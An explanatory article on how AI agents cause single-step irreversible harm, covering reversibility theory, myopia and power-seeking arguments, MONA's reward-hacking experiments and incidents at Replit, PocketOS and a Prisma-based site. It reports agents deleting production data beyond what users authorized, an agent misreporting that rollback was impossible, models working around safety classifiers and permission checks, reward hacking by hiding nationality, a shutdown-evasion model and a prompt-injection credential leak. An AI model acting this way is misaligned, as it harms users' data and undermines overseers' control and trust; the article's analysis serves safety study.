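# Preventing single-step irreversible harm by AI agents without long-term goals

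## What is a single-step irreversible harm?

A single-step irreversible harm is serious damage that an AI agent causes with one tool call and that nobody can undo in time with acceptable expense and effort. The agent needs no long plan or hidden purpose to cause it. An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to take actions such as running commands, calling online services or sending messages, while a plain chatbot only returns text. A tool call is one request by the agent to run a command or use a service. Most agents today run a large language model in a loop. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes one round of this loop, in which the model receives a request or feedback and produces an action, and the tool's output becomes input for the next round.

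Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, keeps an internal log of misbehavior by its agents. Its engineering post about its coding agent, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, describes a case from that log. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in Git, which programmers use to track versions of their code. It can be on the programmer's own machine (a local branch) or on a server that a team shares (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to select some by name, and issued a command to delete them. The request was vague, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

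Only the delete could do harm, because listing branches changes nothing. The delete reached the team's work because the agent had access rights on the shared server, meaning permissions to read, change or remove what was there. An action's blast radius is everything it can damage, given the agent's access. If the agent's rights had been limited to the user's laptop, the same misreading of the request could have deleted some of the user's local branches without affecting the rest of the team.

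### Three tests of irreversibility

Anthropic describes the branch deletion as irreversible. That is a reasonable label for a safety check to apply in advance, but a colleague with an up-to-date copy of a deleted branch could restore it in a minute. Whether a deletion is irreversible depends on whether anyone can restore the earlier state, how hard that is, and whether they do so before the deletion causes harm.

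| Action | Can the earlier state return? | At what cost? | Before harm follows? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting a file that has a backup | Yes, as of the last backup | Some minutes, plus any work since the backup | Usually |
| Sending an email | No, once someone has read it | A correction repairs part of the damage | Only if the recipient has not yet acted on it |
| Moving money | The balance can, if the recipient or the bank cooperates | Fees, delay, perhaps a lawsuit | Not if the owner needed the money that day |
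| Mixing two chemicals that react | Rarely in practice | New materials and a clean-up | Not if the mixture gives off toxic gas at once |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring a state exactly: a full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent responsible must already be able to write that state back without help, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the changed state. An audit log can meet the first condition and fail the others. A backup cannot undo a disclosure, because restoring it does not remove what the recipient learned. Even in the table's easy case, putting back the old version of a file wipes out a colleague's work if the colleague has edited the file since the agent changed it.

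When an earlier state can't be restored, a compensating action may still help. This is a new action that offsets the earlier one, such as a refund. *Task-State Governance* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation message after a mistaken notification, and classes completed financial settlements and lasting physical effects as irreversible. *Revisable by Design* (2026) defines an action as irreversible if no compensation exists or if the cost of compensation is prohibitive. It also separates the agent's own record of events from the world outside it. An operator can always cut the agent's context back to an earlier point, but this doesn't undo an email the agent has already sent.

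Time is the easiest of the three tests to forget. A six-hour restoration is a nuisance for an archive of old reports, but it may come too late for a hospital's medication records.

### States, actions and reachability

Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, supplies a notation for all this. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the standard version, a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $S$, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, a transition function $p(s'|s,a)$ that gives the probability of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The agent's policy $\pi(a|s)$ is its rule for choosing actions: the probability of each action in each state. A policy's score is the expected value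 of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{h-1} \gamma^t \, r(s_t,a_t)$$

where the horizon $h$ is the number of steps that count (it may be infinite). The discount factor shrinks later rewards. At $\gamma = 0.9$ a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, and at $\gamma = 0.5$ for about a tenth of one percent. A myopic agent is one whose choices give no weight to outcomes beyond the present task or a short horizon. In this notation it has a small $h$ or a $\gamma$ close to zero. A deployed language model does not compute such a sum before each tool call, so for agents like Claude Code the notation describes what their choices respond to, and says little about the code inside.

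Irreversibility needs one more definition. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of a state $y$ from a state $x$ as

$$R(x;y) = \max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma_r^{\,N_\pi(x;y)}\right]$$

Here $N_\pi(x;y)$ is the number of steps that policy $\pi$ takes to get from $x$ to $y$, and $\gamma_r$ is a separate discount factor that makes slower routes back count for less. If the best route back takes three steps and is certain to succeed, and $\gamma_r = 0.9$, reachability is $0.9^3$, or about 0.73. With $\gamma_r = 1$, speed doesn't matter, and $R$ is the highest probability of ever getting back.

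An action that leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ is reversible if $s$ can be reached again from $s'$. With $\gamma_r = 1$, a value of $R(s';s) = 1$ means that some policy is certain to return to $s$, and a value of 0 means that no policy ever will. Research on automated planning has long used a similar definition. *POLAR* (2026) summarizes it as the requirement that some sequence of further actions restores the initial state. The definition of $R$ includes neither the reward function nor the agent's discount factor $\gamma$. Reachability is a property of the world and the actions available in it, so it doesn't depend on whether the agent looks one step ahead or a thousand.

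An environment is ergodic if every state is reachable from every other. *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) informally describes this as a world where an agent can eventually recover from any mistake, and notes that most physical systems are not ergodic. Its example is a robot helicopter that is learning to fly and cannot recover on its own after a crash. A mechanic might be able to repair it, so whether the crash counts as irreversible depends on whose actions the set $A$ includes.

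Whether an action is reversible also depends on what the description of the state includes. If the state of an email account is only its list of messages, deleting a sent message restores the earlier state, but no action can restore it if the state also includes what the recipient now knows. Researchers therefore have to choose what to include. In their experiments with Git, Waghmare and Sufi compared branches, files and unfinished merges before and after a recovery, but left out internal logs and timestamps.

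The basic definition does not account for cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) therefore considers whether an agent can reverse an action within a given budget. In its example, every action a shopping agent takes costs 1, except returning an item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart can be reversed in one step at a cost of 1. If the item was added, the agent removes it, and if the product sold out first, the agent searches again.

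Placing the order is harder to undo. If the shop has not yet shipped the item, the agent can cancel, search and refill the cart, for a total cost of 3. If the item has shipped, the agent must return it first, which raises the total to 12. The cost can be higher still, because the product may sell out before the agent refills the cart, which sends the agent back to the search. This loop can repeat any number of times, so the worst-case cost has no upper limit, although under the model's assumptions the agent eventually gets back to the state before the order. Canonaco and colleagues suggest letting an agent act alone when even the worst-case cost of reversal is small, and asking a human otherwise.

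The definition can also include a deadline. *Learning to Undo* (2025) counts an action as reversible only if the old state recurs within a fixed number of steps. This definition shows whether an action can be undone in time only if the limit reflects how quickly harm would follow.

Not every irreversible action is harmful. Krakovna and colleagues contrast an agent that breaks a vase because the vase is on the shortest path with an agent that breaks eggs to make an omelette. Both actions are irreversible, but only breaking the eggs is necessary for the task. Reachability of the earlier state also doesn't measure the amount of damage, since it falls to zero whether the agent breaks one vase or a hundred.

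Severity therefore needs a separate measure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) uses a scale from 0 to 10. A score of 0 means a fully reversible action inside the user's own workspace, such as overwriting a scratch file, and 10 means irreversible harm to a whole company, such as a leak of all its source code. Deleting rows from a live production database that customers depend on scores 7.

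### Four causes of a dangerous action

According to Anthropic's engineers, an agent might take a dangerous action because it is overeager, makes an honest mistake, follows planted instructions, or has a goal of its own.

An overeager action is meant to serve the user's goal but goes beyond what the user authorized. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a problem of authorization, separate from lack of skill. It counts an action as overeager if the user's prompt does not authorize it, even implicitly, and the action changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. In its leading example, a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of five files. Two are junk, two belong to the project, and the fifth looks like a leftover but holds the only copy of the credentials for a production system. A cautious agent deletes the junk and asks about the rest. Three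 of the four agent products tested destroyed the credentials, and the task still counted as a success because the junk was gone.

In one of their experiments, Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out what the user had consented to. When the researchers removed that declaration and left the rest of the prompt unchanged, it overstepped in 17.1%. This suggests that the agent overstepped because it failed to infer boundaries that the prompt didn't state. *SNARE* (2026) reports overeager behavior in 19.51% of benign tasks across several coding agents, but its scenarios were designed to provoke such behavior, so the figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

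An agent makes an honest mistake when it misjudges how much its action will affect, for example by taking a shared resource for a test copy or a colleague's branch for its own. In the system card (a developer's report on a model's testing) for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic describes a model that judged one of its own processes to be broken and shut down every process the user had running on that system. The same model destroyed a user's existing changes in a Git repository. Anthropic lists both cases as reckless, but the line between a reckless act and a mistaken one is often hard to draw. Anthropic attributes the deletion of remote branches to both a misinterpreted instruction and overeagerness in the same passage. The difference matters mostly for the remedy, because telling an agent who owns a branch corrects a mistake but does little about an agent that would have deleted the branch anyway.

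Planted instructions are text that an attacker hides in a file, a web page or a tool's output to redirect the agent, a technique known as prompt injection. In Anthropic's example, a file contains an instruction to post the contents of a credentials file to a web address "for validation". If the agent complies, it gives the secrets away in a single web request.

The remaining possible cause is a goal of the model's own, which is what people usually mean by a misaligned model. The engineers wrote that they did not see this in practice. Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 is broadly consistent with that. Anthropic's monitoring caught the model working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, and in those cases the model was trying to finish the user's task. However, Anthropic was monitoring its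 own product, and the *System Card* also reports that Mythos 5.1 is unusually good at controlling what its visible reasoning contains, which Anthropic takes as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. A goal of the model's own therefore remains a possible cause, but the record contains much less evidence for it than for the others.

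Overeagerness, honest mistakes and planted instructions can lead an agent to cause harm even if it has no long-term goal. An agent with a horizon of one step picks the action with the highest immediate reward. If its reward for cleaning up depends only on how few old branches remain, deleting the remote ones scores best, and the agent oversteps because of what the reward $r$ leaves out. If the agent mistakes a shared server for a test server, its estimate of the state $s$ is wrong. A planted instruction changes the input to the agent's policy. Changing the discount factor $\gamma$ fixes none of these problems.

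A program can do such damage without having any goals. Hardy, in *The Confused Deputy*, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory to record usage statistics, and the company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could choose a file to receive debugging output, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing information was lost. The code that wrote the output was correct when it was written, but in Hardy's analysis it became wrong when the compiler received permission to write in that directory.

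Anthropic's defense is to block the action before it runs, whatever the cause. A check that allows or blocks a proposed action is called a gate. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model does this check. A gate's miss rate is the share of dangerous actions it lets through, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless actions it blocks.

The two rates are easy to misread because they have different denominators. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 tool calls, of which 20 are dangerous. A gate with a miss rate of 10% and a false-alarm rate of 1% lets 2 dangerous calls run and stops about 100 harmless ones. Its operator could lower the miss rate to zero by blocking everything, but the agent would then be useless. In Anthropic's system, the agent typically has to retry once after a false alarm, while the team may lose its branches after a miss.

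## Is an agent without long-term goals safer?

An agent without long-term goals has less reason to gather power, deceive people or resist shutdown. But it has no more reason than other agents to be careful with the things it can destroy, and sometimes it has less. How far each point applies depends on which of three things "no long-term goals" means.

An agent with a short reward horizon ignores everything beyond the next step or the next few. An agent with a task-bound goal may plan over hundreds of steps, but nothing that happens after the task ends affects its score. An agent with no stable goal doesn't push consistently toward any outcome, so repeated runs of the same request may go wrong in different ways.

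Suppose each agent receives the request to clean up old branches. The agent with a short horizon deletes the remote ones at once, as before. The agent with a task-bound goal might first seek the access rights it needs, but it gives no weight to what the team finds on Monday. The agent with no stable goal might delete the remote branches in one run and ask a question in the next.

### Less reason to seek power

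The case for myopic agents starts from the worry that agents with long-term goals may seek power. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that a capable agent with a flawed objective will tend to do so, because power helps with almost any objective. One way to think of power is as the number of options an agent has, since more options make it more likely that one of them leads to the agent's goal. Staying switched on, acquiring resources and preventing changes to its own goals all keep options open. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) counts self-preservation as power-seeking because an agent that no longer exists has no power to pursue anything.

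Carlsmith gives a small-scale illustration from an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI players learned hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders were rewarded only for staying out of sight, yet they learned to take control of the blocks and ramps and lock them in place.

Gaining power usually means giving something up now for a later benefit. For instance, an agent might behave well throughout testing so that its developer will deploy it, but this only makes sense if the agent cares about rewards after deployment. Carlsmith therefore expects myopic agents to have weaker incentives to deceive and to hoard resources.

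Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a simple model of the shutdown case. An agent earns a reward $r$ per step, and at each step people shut it down with probability $p$. If it leaves the off switch alone, its expected discounted reward is

$$\frac{r}{1-\gamma(1-p)}$$

If it disables the switch at once, it pays a one-time cost $C$, earns nothing in that step, and then collects $r$ forever:

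$$-C + \frac{\gamma r}{1-\gamma}$$

With $p$ = 1% and $\gamma = 0.99$, leaving the switch alone is worth about $50r$ and disabling it is worth $99r - C$, so the agent gains by disabling it unless $C$ exceeds about $49r$. At $\gamma = 0.5$, the values are about $2r$ and $r - C$, so the agent would leave the switch alone even if $C$ were zero. The model is crude because it assumes that a takeover always succeeds and that the chance of shutdown never changes, but it shows why the discount factor matters so much to this argument.

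Some people dispute the worry about far-sighted agents. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) calls the informal arguments unpersuasive and finds that many recent theorems about power-seeking do not clearly show that agents would pursue their goals to catastrophic lengths. Carlsmith treats the link between flawed objectives and power-seeking as an empirical claim, and allows that training might produce systems that plan well but never consider seizing power. If the critics are right, long-term goals are less dangerous than Carlsmith fears, and an operator gains less by avoiding them.

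Carlsmith also distinguishes passive damage, such as nuclear contamination, from damage done by an adversary. Contamination is hard to clean up, but it isn't trying to spread. Damage done by a myopic agent is closer to the passive kind, because the agent has no long-range motive to delete the backups, falsify the logs or behave well only when tested. This doesn't prevent single-step harm, but it makes an operator's ordinary precautions more likely to be working when a mistake happens.

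There are two exceptions. First, an outside attacker can plant instructions for the agent. Second, an agent with a short horizon still has a motive to get around a check that blocks its current task. Anthropic's monitoring caught its model doing this with broken permission checks.

Carlsmith has doubts about relying on myopia too. People have long-term projects, such as running factories, and will want agents that pursue them. Reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps also seems likely to produce far-sighted agents by default. And a very capable agent can do a lot of harm in a short time.

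### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent with a task-bound goal and tried to prove that it would not seek power. The agent runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It can act only by displaying lines of text on a screen, and the operator types replies and gives rewards between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode, and any remaining steps earn no reward.

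The agent maximizes reward for the current episode only. Every reward for that episode is final by the time the operator leaves and acts in the outside world. Even a brilliant agent that saw exactly how to take over the world would gain no reward by doing so.

This leaves a loophole, because the agent might come to believe that its reward is whatever number the computer's memory holds, and try to trick the operator into having someone tamper with that memory later. Cohen and colleagues respond by making the agent favor models of the world that need little memory during an episode. They assume that an accurate model of the room plus the outside world needs more memory than a model of the room alone. Under that assumption, they prove that a heavy enough penalty on memory makes the agent very likely to settle eventually on a harmless model. The proof covers only the long run, and nobody could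 run the algorithm, because it would have to simulate the entire world alongside many alternatives.

An agent that doesn't care about the outside world has no motive to take it over, but it also has no motive to prevent damage there. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that threatens to cause harm outside unless the operator gives it a high reward. The agent would have no incentive to call off the threat afterwards. They think the danger is small, since the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room.

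That answer depends on isolating the agent from the outside world during each episode. An agent with a network connection and a delete command can cause irreversible harm within the episode without persuading anyone to act for it. The argument that the agent has no reason to seek power also weakens, because outside events can now affect its reward before the episode ends. Deployed coding agents have, at most, goals limited to their current task, but they are not isolated in this way.

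### What MONA's experiments found

Google DeepMind has tried short-horizon training on real language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward by doing something its designers would not want. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns the high reward, while multi-step reward hacking requires an undesired strategy of at least two necessary steps.

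MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, so the agent learns to set things up for later. MONA sets $\gamma = 0$ and trains the agent to pick the action with the highest value of

$$r^I(s,a) + r^A(s,a)$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing the action's results. The agent can still learn to take actions that help later, but only if the overseer can see in advance why they would help.

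The researchers compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, the first two of which used DeepMind's own Gemini 1.5 Flash model.

In the first, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. An automatic grader scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests that its own code could easily pass. With MONA, it received less measured reward, but its code did better on high-quality tests it had not seen.

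In the second experiment, the model summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the application from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. In one summary of a Welsh teacher's application, the model wrote favorably about a low debt ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote with concern about the teacher's low disposable income. The MONA model did about as well as possible without using nationality, and changing the nationality did not change its performance.

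The third setting was a simple grid on which an agent pushes a block into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it detects a block going in, so an agent that first obstructs the camera can score twice. Agents that optimized over longer horizons learned to do this, but the fully myopic agent did not.

The overseer's independence mattered. In the loan setting, the researchers replaced the overseer's prediction with a measured result. They had a frozen copy of the model finish the task and used its score as the approval. The model went back to encoding nationality, even though it was still optimizing only one step.

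These results are good, but MONA addresses a different problem from a bad deletion. Farquhar and colleagues state that MONA "does not help when reward hacking only uses a single step". In the programming setting, the model could still write code that detected the expected tests and returned memorized answers, without any planning. The researchers don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think better monitoring is enough, and they note that it removes an incentive to misbehave without guaranteeing good behavior.

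The paper's advice most directly relevant to irreversible actions is to keep each step safely smaller than one that could do unacceptable damage. This is hard to arrange for an agent with tools, because even a single web request, which the paper gives as an example of a natural step, can delete a database. The designer would have to change what the request does. The paper mentions one such change, stopping a computer-using agent from fully deleting files, but warns that in the real world there are usually many ways to bring about the same result.

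### The future that a myopic agent ignores

Far-sighted agents try to keep their options open. This is worrying when it means trying to stay switched on, but it also gives them a reason not to break things they will need later. An agent with a short horizon lacks both the motive to stay switched on and this reason to avoid damage.

Suppose an action pays 1 now and destroys an income of 0.1 per step, starting from the next step. The discounted loss is

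$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} 0.1\,\gamma^t = \frac{0.1\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

and the agent acts if this is less than 1. The break-even point is $\gamma = 1/1.1$, or about 0.909. The table also gives the loss if someone restores the income after ten steps.

| Discount factor $\gamma$ | Loss if the income never returns | Loss if it returns after ten steps | Does the agent act if the loss is permanent? |
|---|---|---|---|
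| 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 | Yes |
| 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.76 | No |
| 0.99 | 9.90 | 0.95 | No |

At $\gamma = 0.99$ the permanent loss is more than ten times the temporary one, so the agent has a strong reason to care whether anyone can undo the action. At $\gamma = 0.5$ the two losses differ by about 0.0001, so an agent that discounts this steeply has practically no reason to treat an irreversible action differently from one that causes a ten-step outage.

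The example also shows why an operator can't simply choose a longer horizon. In Saklakov's model, if the chance of shutdown is 1% per step and disabling the off switch is free, the break-even discount factor also happens to be 0.909. With these numbers, any agent patient enough to spare the income is also patient enough to disable the switch. The two thresholds would differ with other numbers, but a higher $\gamma$ would still strengthen both motives.

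Foresight also doesn't make an agent account for effects that its reward leaves out. If the 0.1 per step goes to a colleague and doesn't count in the agent's reward, the agent acts at every value of $\gamma$.

A longer horizon can lead to a worse outcome. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step problem in which an agent that looks one step ahead ends with a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead ends with −91 because the middle step of the bad path looks attractive.

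An overseer can supply the foresight the agent lacks. In the income example, an overseer who applies a discount factor of 0.95 would set the approval term at −1.9. The total is then 1 − 1.9 = −0.9, and an agent with $\gamma = 0$ refrains. This works only if the overseer knows about the income. An overseer who mistakes the production database for a test copy will approve its deletion. Side-effect penalties are another way to include the value of lost options in the reward.

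### Does catastrophe require competence?

Everything so far assumes that a careless agent can do serious damage. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under the conditions they set out, random or simple behavior is safe and catastrophe comes from pursuing a wrong objective very competently. If this held for deployed agents, single-step accidents would be a minor problem.

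The intuition that an agent without long-term goals is safer comes from imagining a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls its joints, the robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent robot pursuing an arbitrary goal may rearrange the world beyond recognition.

The formal version compares two numbers. $V_0$ is the best expected result of a policy that someone picks knowing nothing about the environment or the designer's preferences. $\bar V$ is the best expected result of a highly capable agent whose reward function contains no such information either, and $\bar\sigma$ is the spread of its results. The researchers assume that $\bar V$ is far below $V_0$, and they call a result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$ somewhere between the two. To keep a highly capable agent above the threshold, the reward function must contain at least this much information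 about what the designer wants:

$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\; d_{\text{KL}}\!\left(\text{Bern}(V^\dagger)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(\bar V + \bar\sigma/2)\right)$$

The first factor contains $p_{\text{att}}$, the chance that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. When that chance is tiny, the designer has to specify an enormous number of acceptable alternatives. For a coding agent, the researchers suggest that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that a safe reward might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes. The second factor measures how far the safety threshold is from what an arbitrary goal would produce.

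The theorem supports the part of the claim about competence, but the part about random behavior is an assumption. The researchers never set the threshold above $V_0$, so the best uninformed policy counts as safe by definition. $V_0$ is also an average, which can stay high even if a policy occasionally causes a disaster. A policy that scores 0.8 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and −1 in the other still averages about 0.798.

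Experimental evidence suggests that agents often fail without pursuing any wrong goal. For *The Hot Mess of AI* (2026), Hägele, Gema and colleagues, a group that includes Anthropic researchers and fellows, ran models on the same questions at least 30 times. They split the models' errors into bias, which stays the same from run to run, and variance, which changes. A model that consistently pursued the wrong goal would produce bias. They call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence".

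Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025, on science questions, coding tasks and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance, meaning inconsistency between attempts, rather than from repeating the same mistake. This held even between long and short attempts at the same coding task, where the scores barely differed. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, while their errors on the hardest ones tended to be less consistent, though that trend was noisy. The researchers expect future AI systems to cause something like industrial accidents more often than they consistently pursue a wrong goal.

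An incoherent agent can still do irreversible harm. If an agent cleans up correctly in 99 runs and wipes a production database in the hundredth, its mean squared error is 0.01, and 99% of that is variance. Hägele and colleagues observe that running the model again often fixes an incoherent failure. An operator can therefore sample several proposed commands and compare them before running one, but resampling after the database has been wiped won't restore it.

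Whether such failures become catastrophes depends largely on access rights. Marklund and colleagues describe a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. If it acts at random, they expect minor disruptions at most, because even writing a change that someone accepts takes skill. A competent agent rewarded for reducing outages might loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, alter the simulator so that its code still passes, and cause a blackout.

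But the random agent in this example is harmless partly because somebody reviews its changes. Suppose instead that it has direct access to 50 commands, one of which deletes the grid's control database. If it picks commands at random, the chance that it deletes the database within 50 calls is $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%. The agent needs no skill to do this, because other people have already written the delete command. Similarly, Hardy's compiler destroyed a billing file just by writing to it.

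Language-model agents are much less likely than a random agent to call the delete command for no reason. But they are skilled enough to write a valid destructive command from scratch, and they can still be wrong about which server it will run on. They therefore fall between the two cases that Marklund and colleagues compare, the uninformed policy and the near-perfect optimizer. Marklund and colleagues leave the safety of deployed models with frozen parameters to future work. Their claim is most plausible for catastrophes on the scale of a ruined world, which one careless command is rarely enough to cause. It is much weaker for a lost database or a misdirected payment.

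An operator can also limit an agent's access without determining what its goals are. Carlsmith compares this to hiring a contractor without giving him access to the company's bank account. This precaution would fail if the contractor wanted the money and was a good enough hacker. It is more dependable with a myopic agent, which has no reason to spend a month looking for a way in.

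## What has gone wrong in deployed agents, and how often?

In the best-documented public incidents, a coding agent with access to live data destroyed it while trying to get past a small obstacle. The owners usually got most or all of the data back, though not always in time to avoid disruption. Nobody knows how often such incidents happen. Anthropic has estimated what share of its customers' agent actions are irreversible, but not what share do harm.

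### Replit, July 2025

Replit sells a service for "vibe coding", in which a user describes an app in plain language and an AI agent writes it. Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, spent nine days building an app this way. According to SaaStr, the app's production (live) database held 1,206 records of executives and at least 1,196 company profiles.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change anything, and had repeated the instruction eleven times in capital letters. During the freeze, the agent queried the database, got empty results, and then wiped the live data.

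The agent could reach the live data because Replit apps at the time used a single database for both development and real customers. SaaStr had assumed there were two. The freeze was only an instruction in a conversation, and SaaStr found no way to enforce a freeze on Replit. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, did not dispute the main facts. He wrote that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" and called this unacceptable (Fortune, 2025).

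The agent then told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin found that the rollback worked, according to his post quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). The Stack reported that Replit had already documented that rollbacks cover database changes. SaaStr calls the agent's claim a deception, but also says the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation, so it may simply have been wrong. Either way, the false claim was dangerous because a user who believes it may give up on data that can still be recovered.

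When Lemkin questioned the agent, it replied that it had "panicked" at the empty results. This reply is weak evidence about the cause, because a language model explaining an earlier action is producing new text, which can be plausible without being correct.

Replit has since separated the development and production databases. It now says the agent cannot modify the production database, although changes the agent makes to the development database's structure, including deleted tables, carry over to production when the user publishes the app.

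### PocketOS, April 2026

PocketOS makes software that car-rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On April 24, 2026, the AI code editor Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database in nine seconds. The company's founder, Crane, gave the fullest account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

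The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it hit a credential mismatch. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a virtual disk) at Railway, PocketOS's hosting company. To do this it needed an API token, a kind of password that programs use to send commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also gave access to everything else in the account. The agent sent a single `volumeDelete` request with the volume's ID. Railway's server accepted the token and deleted the volume without requiring confirmation.

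The volume held the production data. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. It also quoted a rule from its instructions against destructive commands that the user had not requested. That rule was about Git commands, so it covered a database volume only by analogy, but nobody had asked the agent to delete anything.

Crane and Railway give different accounts of the token and the backups. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited by operation, environment or resource. Replying for Railway, staff member Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers could already limit a token to one workspace or project, but he conceded that the steps for creating a token did not make this choice obvious. These limits control which part of an account a token can access, but Crane also complained that a token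 made for managing domain names could delete a disk.

Crane wrote that Railway stored backups on the same volume as the data, so both were lost and PocketOS was left with a three-month-old copy. Abdelwahab wrote that Railway also keeps disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable. The accounts are partly compatible. Railway later wrote in a support thread, *What are best practices for backing up the production data?*, that it was separating backups from volumes so that one deletion could not remove both. This suggests that Crane was right about the backups he could see but didn't know about the ones at the other site.

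PocketOS therefore restored the old copy. On Saturday morning, rental businesses had no record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell him whether it could recover the data. On Sunday he posted that Railway had recovered it. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, told ABC News that the restoration took 30 minutes once he and Crane were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*).

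So the data was recoverable all along, and the harm came from the delay in recovering it. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website for 48 hours before destroying them, but the same command through the API took effect immediately. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced the same 48-hour hold for the API a week after the incident.

### A live database in place of a disposable one, July 2026

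In July 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Opus 5 had wiped the database of a personal website. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"; Antipov, 2026), in Russian, is the most detailed retelling. The developer was reworking some pages and had connected the agent directly to the live database, hosted by Supabase. The agent had permission to run commands and to repair problems in the database's structure by itself.

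It did this with a tool from Prisma, a database-software company, that handles changes to a database's structure, called migrations. To plan a migration, the version the agent used first empties a disposable "shadow database", then replays all the earlier migrations in it. The agent ran `prisma migrate diff` and gave the address of the live database as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began to rebuild them from an outdated folder of migrations. Two tables that the folder did not describe disappeared altogether.

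The command's name suggests a harmless comparison. Prisma showed no warning before it emptied the database, because emptying a shadow database is normal. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, a post on Prisma's blog, Madden (2026) argues that such losses "aren't really agent failures" but failures of the tools. Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument, because the post promotes a new version that needs no shadow database. The argument is still fair, because a tired programmer could paste the same address into the same field. But the agent did choose the wrong address, and the developer had given it the means to act on its mistake.

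The agent stopped within minutes and told the developer that it had destroyed the database, a more accurate report than Lemkin got from Replit's agent. Antipov writes that backups saved only part of the data. According to the AI Incident Database's *Prisma* page, the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. All of this comes from one developer's account.

### Two cases with weaker evidence

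In September 2026 another developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. This is weak evidence, because the developer later removed the post and TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* treats the file loss as an allegation.

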